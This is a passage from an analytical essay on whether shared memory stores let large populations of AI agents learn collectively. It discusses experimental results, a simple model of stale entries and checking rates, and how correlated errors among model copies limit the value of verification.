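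Much of the benefit depended on adapting skills to each agent. Yang and colleagues tested this on five families by having the server write one skill per family for all agents.

| Model | Learned alone | One skill for everyone | Adapted to each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 48.8% | 48.8% | 58.5% |
| GLM-5 | 48.8% | 56.1% | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 39.0% | 43.9% | 56.1% |

Qwen gained nothing from the common skill, and the other two models gained less than half as much from it as from adapted skills. A skill that works for one model may not suit another, so a store may serve a mixed group of agents best by keeping several versions of the same advice. These five families gained more than the average of all 20. They contain only about 41 tasks, so one task changes a score by more than two points.

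Sharing can also speed up changes to the agents themselves. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes coding agents that share experience as they modify their own design. They fixed bugs in their framework in an average of 1.4 rounds, compared with 5 for existing methods of self-improvement. Like the test with ten ExpeL agents, this is evidence that groups learn faster, but they could still end up at the same level as agents that don't share.

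### No long test with many agents

These populations are very small compared with the thousands or millions of copies in the argument that gains compound. ShareMem had 20 simulated users in one test and 56 in another, SkillClaw had eight, and FederatedSkill had three. The runs were also short. SkillClaw simulated six days in six rounds, and none of the experiments followed a store through months of work. Yang and colleagues leave tests with tens or hundreds of agents to future research because they would take so much computation.

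GitHub compared Copilot users with and without memory during ordinary work, but didn't vary how many agents wrote to each memory store. There seems to be no published experiment that measures how well hundreds of agents do new tasks after sharing a store for months.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analyzes more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments made there by about 185,000 active agents over eight months, but it studies how agents post and doesn't measure whether they get better at any task. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) finds that the agents interacted a great deal but changed little, and that no agent or idea became a lasting point of reference. Evidently, contact between many agents isn't enough to build common knowledge. But a forum is a weak test of shared memory, because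 agents there don't have to check old posts, correct them or use them in later tasks.

### The curve that would settle the question

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes a "Memory Scaling Law", in which performance rises as relevant experience accumulates, then levels off when storage capacity or the computation for reading and writing memory runs short. Testing this hypothesis for shared memory would require varying both the number of contributors and how long experience accumulates.

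An experiment could give groups of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 agents the same model and let them work for six months, or for as many tasks as agents normally do in that time. They would learn only from their own attempts. Every month, the researchers would test them on new tasks with no memory, with private memory and with a shared store, then plot G over time for each group.

If sharing experience helps only by covering more situations, each fourfold increase in agents should help less than the last. Suppose unfamiliar situations cause a single agent to fail in 16 percent of tasks, and each fourfold increase halves that share. Groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 agents would then fail for this reason in 8, 4, 2 and 1 percent of tasks, so the successive gains would be 8, 4, 2 and 1 percentage points. If the gains compounded, they would instead stay the same size or grow.

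A success rate can't rise above 100 percent, so on a fixed set of tasks, even compounding gains would eventually look like a plateau. To detect compounding, the researchers would need progressively harder tasks, including some that no agent could complete at the start without building on what others had found. They could then measure the hardest tasks each group can complete. If the larger groups' lead kept growing, their experience would be compounding.

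If gains levelled off as more agents shared experience, agents might be reading too little of a store that still held useful experience. Researchers could test this by giving each agent more entries. When Hu and colleagues did so on Mind2Web, Qwen's score rose from 41.45 with one lesson to 47.48 with five, then stayed at about 47 with eight and ten. In that small pool, the limit on how many lessons agents read doesn't seem to have held them back.

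The experiment would also have to be large. If agents succeed about half the time, detecting a difference of three percentage points in success rate with 80 percent probability takes about 4,400 independent tasks per group, and detecting a difference of one point takes about 39,000. Giving every group the same tasks would reduce the number needed. Even so, the 252 web tasks in ShareMem, each run three times, would be too few to distinguish gains that are still growing slowly from gains that have stopped growing.

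## Whether decay sets a lasting limit on collective learning

Nobody has run an experiment large enough to show whether the gains from sharing level off, but arithmetic can show when decay would cause that. Entries in a shared store go stale as the world changes, and agents correct the stale ones they find. If agents can check only a fixed number of entries each week, stale entries pile up as the store grows. If checking keeps pace with the store's growth, the store can go on growing, and decay mainly adds work.

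### A formula for the stale share

This model is only an illustration, with numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. It has three quantities:

- s is the share of correct entries that go stale each week.
- c is the share of all entries that agents check each week, picked at random.
- d is the chance that checking a stale entry leads an agent to correct it.

Let x be the share of entries that are stale. The correct entries make up 1 − x of the store, so s(1 − x) of the store goes stale each week. Agents check a share c of the stale entries and correct a share d of those, so c·d·x of the store becomes correct again. As stale entries accumulate, fewer correct ones are left to go stale and agents come across more that need fixing. The stale share therefore settles where the two flows are equal:

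s(1 − x) = c·d·x

Moving the terms with x to one side gives s = x(s + c·d), so

x = s / (s + c·d)

Suppose 2 percent of correct entries go stale each week, agents make 1,000 checks a week in a store of 10,000 entries, and a check succeeds 80 percent of the time. Then s is 0.02, c is 0.1 and d is 0.8, and the stale share settles at 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.08), or 20 percent. A store that started with no stale entries would reach 10 percent in about seven weeks.

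If the store grows to 100,000 entries while agents still make 1,000 checks a week, the share they check each week falls to 0.01, and the stale share rises to 0.02 / 0.028, or about 71 percent. The store would then hold about 28,600 correct entries, up from 8,000, but an agent that picked an entry at random would usually get a stale one.

A fixed amount of checking also limits the number of correct entries. At 40,000 correct entries, 800 would go stale each week, which is the most that 1,000 checks can repair. The limit would be higher for as long as agents kept adding entries that contained something new.

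The same problem arises for search engines, which keep copies of web pages that other people edit. Cho and Garcia-Molina point out in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness* that a copy becomes harder to keep fresh as it grows, so it matters more which parts the software updates first.

### How fast real entries go stale

Real entries may go stale more slowly than in this example. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked the official registry of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. In 30 days, 3.3 percent of the descriptions changed, or less than 1 percent a week.

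People seem to correct some kinds of entries very rarely. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8 percent of the configuration files for AI tools had never changed since they were first saved. Such files often contain standing instructions for coding agents, and one in OpenAI's Codex repository told agents for 24 days to update a document that no longer existed.

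The formula's assumption of a constant decay rate is also too simple. Over 89 days, 19 percent of the registry's entries changed, far fewer than the 73 percent predicted by compounding the daily rate. This is probably because some entries change repeatedly while most stay the same. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) examined 269 instruction files and found that those left unrevised through more code changes did not contain more dead references. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for predicting how many entries in a real store are stale.

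### More checks, better-chosen checks and pruning

The stale share of a store need not rise from 20 to 71 percent if checking grows with the number of agents. If each agent makes ten checks a week, 100 agents make 1,000 checks and 1,000 agents make 10,000. A store that grows tenfold along with its population then stays 20 percent stale, and no agent has to do more work.

This assumes that the agents don't also speed up the decay. A thousand agents rewriting the same code would make notes about it go out of date sooner. If ten times as many agents made ten times as many checks and ten times as many code changes, the share of stale notes in a store of the same size would stay the same.

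Agents can also check entries only when they are about to use them, as GitHub's Copilot agents do. The amount of checking then depends on how much agents use the store, not on its size. In the formula, c becomes the number of times a week that agents use an entry. An entry they use weekly is stale 2.4 percent of the time, and one they use once a year is stale 57 percent of the time. Because each check catches 80 percent of stale entries, agents would act on outdated information in about 0.5 percent of uses of the first entry and 11 percent of uses of the second, so the rare discoveries that make pooling attractive remain the least reliable.

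Agents that can't check every memory before using it may choose poorly which ones to check. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six memories and let them look up the sources of two before making a business decision. One memory was a warning against repeating a discount that had lost customers, but a later record had withdrawn the warning. Six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, looked up that memory's source in only about one episode in five. When the warning was out of date, they followed it about three-quarters of the time.

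The agents nearly always decided correctly once they had seen the newer record. With four lookups instead of two, they checked the warning in 89 percent of episodes. In a related test, adding a one-sentence instruction to prefer checking memories that state a limit or prohibition raised the number of correct decisions from 16 out of 150 to all 150. The stale memory in that test was of this kind, so the instruction might help less with other kinds.

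Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, offer a more general way to choose. They value a check at

min{q·ℓ, (1 − q)·g}

where q is the probability that an entry is stale, ℓ is the loss from using it if it is, and g is the gain from using it if it isn't. If both ℓ and g are 10, a check is worth 5 when q is 0.5 but only 0.5 when q is 0.05 or 0.95. An agent that is nearly sure of the answer gains little by checking. The software also takes into account how often agents use the entry and how long the answer is likely to stay valid, then approves a check only if it is worth more than the work it would displace.

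Wu and colleagues tested this with one small model, Qwen3-8B, which received 26 memory entries and worked for 2,000 steps in a simulated world where paths closed and settings changed without notice. Without maintenance, the agent succeeded in 85.8 percent of steps that relied on an entry that was still correct, and in 6.3 percent of those that relied on an outdated one. Software that weighed the value of each check, and made at most 12 per 100 steps, raised overall success from 51.1 to 71.9 percent. An agent that made as many checks without weighing their value reached 61.9 percent. When Wu and colleagues removed the limit, their software still used only 11 percent of steps for checking.

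Pruning can also keep stale entries from building up. Suppose a store deletes any entry that no agent has successfully checked for four weeks. If the checks are reliable, even the remaining entries that were checked longest ago have only about an 8 percent chance of being stale, however many the agents add. But with 1,000 checks a week, the store can never keep more than 4,000 entries. In Wu and colleagues' test, software that correctly identified every stale entry and withheld it reached only 53.8 percent overall, because the agent then had no information to use.

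Some facts change too fast to be worth storing. *Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages* (2020) describes the result that a search engine with limited capacity may do best to ignore the pages that change most often. A company's agents could look up the number of open bugs each time they need it instead of storing it.

### Errors that all copies share

More reviewers help only if they miss different stale entries. In the formula, each check misses a stale entry at random 20 percent of the time. Suppose instead that every copy of a model will go on believing a fifth of the entries after they become false. No copy ever corrects these entries, so in the long run all of them are stale. The table compares random misses with shared ones, assuming in the shared case that agents catch all the other stale entries they check.

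| Entries checked each week | Stale share, random misses | Stale share, shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71% | 73% |
| 10% | 20% | 33% |
| 100% | 2% | 22% |

A company can pay to bring the stale share as close to zero as it likes if misses are random, but the share never falls below 20 percent if misses are shared.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on copies. The researchers asked teams of up to 30 copies of the same model to estimate quantities that people can only roughly guess, then averaged the answers. They did this with 15 open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. For the typical model, the average of 30 copies' answers had 1.7 percent less error than a single copy's answer. If the copies' errors on each question had been independent and without a common bias, the reduction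 would have been 74 to 79 percent. Letting the copies debate reduced the spread of their answers by 93 percent but hardly changed their shared error.

A standard formula converts such overlap into an equivalent number of independent opinions:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of reviewers and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of any two. Each reviewer counts in full if ρ is 0, and all of them together count as one if ρ is 1. The group can't be worth more than 1/ρ independent reviewers, no matter how many join. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's main test, ρ was about 0.91 for two copies of the typical model, so 30 copies were worth about 1.1 independent reviewers.

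Using different models helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families on a language task. The nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same overlap could not raise that above 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reported that three leading models from different companies were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, which made them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. A second version of one smaller model, trained from a different random seed, added only 0.11 of a judge.

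A group can therefore vote for a wrong answer even when some of its members have the right one. For 98.4 percent of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly. A majority vote got 84.3 percent right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. A shared memory store that promotes whatever most agents confirm could likewise lose a correct entry that only a minority confirms.

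None of these experiments tested stale entries, and most gave the models no way to try out an answer. When an old test command fails, the error message gives every copy evidence of a problem. Shared errors matter most when a claim is hard to test. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models and found that checking helped most on mathematical and logical problems. Models gained most when a model from a different family checked their solutions, and least when they checked their own.

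A model that starts over can still repeat its earlier mistake. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six small models answer questions about medical images. When a model had answered wrongly and tried the question again without seeing its first answer, the new answer matched or fitted the old mistake 79 percent of the time. Tests that agents write for themselves can also be unreliable. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) concludes that an agent revising its own procedures needs at least one signal outside its control before it adopts a change. That signal could be a customer's complaint or a test suite that the agent can't edit.

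### Will better models end the decay?

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum essay from early 2026, argues that poor memory is a temporary weakness. It proposes that agents keep a few short notes always in view and store detailed documentation to consult when needed. Writing such notes is hard because a model has to judge what a fresh copy won't already know and how that copy will react to them. The essay expects this to improve as models become more capable, and suggests that developers can train for it directly:

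1. A model completes a task and writes notes.
2. A new copy receives the notes and attempts another task, usually a similar one but sometimes an unrelated one.
3. Training rewards the combined result, with a penalty for long notes.
4. Over a long series of tasks, the model also learns to edit or remove notes that are wrong.

The unrelated tasks should teach the model when to ignore a note, and the penalty should limit bloat, but the author hadn't tested this training method. The essay also roughly estimates that an agent with room for 500,000 tokens of notes that writes 10,000 a day would run out after 50 days. By then, a new model may be available that can compress the old notes and has room for more.

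The results so far partly support this argument. Stronger models generally lost less when they rewrote their lessons, but even the four recent agents that could organize their memory freely had fallen below their best scores by update 400.

The opposing argument is that decay will last because the world keeps changing and lessons lose the details of when they apply. Losing those details looks avoidable, since GPT-5.4 did far better with whole solved puzzles than with lessons it kept editing. The world will still change, and even an agent that records the right test command in March can't know that developers will replace it in June. But the effects of such changes can be limited, since agents with outdated experience recovered most of their lost success by reading back the result of each action.

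In the formula, better models can raise d, and can raise c by making checks take fewer resources, but they can't stop entries from going stale as the world changes. They may also make the remaining errors harder to find. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that stronger models make fewer obvious mistakes and more internally consistent ones, which reviewers more often accept. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of more accurate models are more likely to agree when both are wrong. A store run by better models would probably contain fewer errors, but additional copies of those models might catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

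Ryan Greenblatt points to the same difficulty in a reply to Patel that thezvi quotes in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He thinks current models learn less well on the job than people do, partly because they are worse at judging whether their own work went well. He regards this as a difference of degree and says models are improving.

### A ceiling, a slower rate or a running cost

Decay can affect collective learning in three ways. It can require agents to keep spending part of their time maintaining the shared memory, even as they continue to learn. It can slow learning without stopping it. Or it can set a limit on what agents learn together that more agents and more time won't raise.

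Decay probably creates continuing maintenance work rather than setting a lasting limit where checks are quick and reliable, as in most software work, the use of online tools and many office procedures. In the example, keeping the stale share at 20 percent requires checking a tenth of the store each week, whatever its size. A larger store needs more checks, so a company would eventually drop entries that cost more to check than they save, but it could still add useful ones.

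Learning is more likely to slow down where tests exist but are slow or expensive, as in laboratory science, drug development and sales. Forethought argues that AI systems will also understand their own inventions less well than older methods, because nobody has yet written the textbooks, discussions and code that would explain them. This would make each step of progress take longer, but if it slows every step equally, progress can still speed up from one step to the next.

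Slow feedback sets a lasting limit on collective learning when lessons go out of date before anyone can confirm them. Suppose it takes five years to learn whether a kind of contract works well, and every two years half of the lessons that still hold about such contracts go out of date. Only about 18 percent of the original lessons would still hold when the results came in, no matter how many agents took part.

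Collective learning is also likely to hit a ceiling where no test can settle a claim and the copies share the same mistake, as with judgments about long-range strategy or the causes of one-time events. Forecasting is a similar case because the answers arrive late. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

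Agents may face a separate limit on skills that nobody can fully write down. Commenters on *Prosaic Continual Learning* doubted that a model could reach the level of the best chess players by reading notes, even though it can learn the rules that way. This limit need not be permanent, since developers could train each new generation of models on the previous one's experience.

### What this implies for large AI populations

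These results suggest that a shared store helps a large AI population least where situations are new and feedback is slow, though no experiment has tested this directly. If a situation is new to every agent, the store has no entry about it, and a search may return an entry that only looks relevant. If feedback is slow, agents can't tell whether that entry works. Adding more copies of the same agent helps little, because they are likely to misjudge the entry in the same way.

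Shared memory can help when a situation is new to one agent but familiar to others. ShareMem's gains came from such cases and vanished once agents had their own experience of the websites. A million copies could therefore learn very quickly from each other in debugging, or in research where experiments take hours. They would gain much less from sharing when negotiating an unprecedented treaty or planning an industry's next twenty years.

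Large populations of AI agents would have other advantages in work on treaties and long-range plans, such as speed and the ability to consider many plans at once. People also get slow feedback on such work, but the forecasting results suggest that their mistakes overlap less than those of copies of the same agent, so a group of people may gain more from pooling its judgments.

Including different models could make a population more varied. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the group went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. Its majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 90.0 percent for the six leading models and 93.3 percent for the best three. Agreement among copies of the same model is weak evidence that they are right. If their errors correlate at 0.9, a million agreeing copies count for about 1.1 independent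 opinions.
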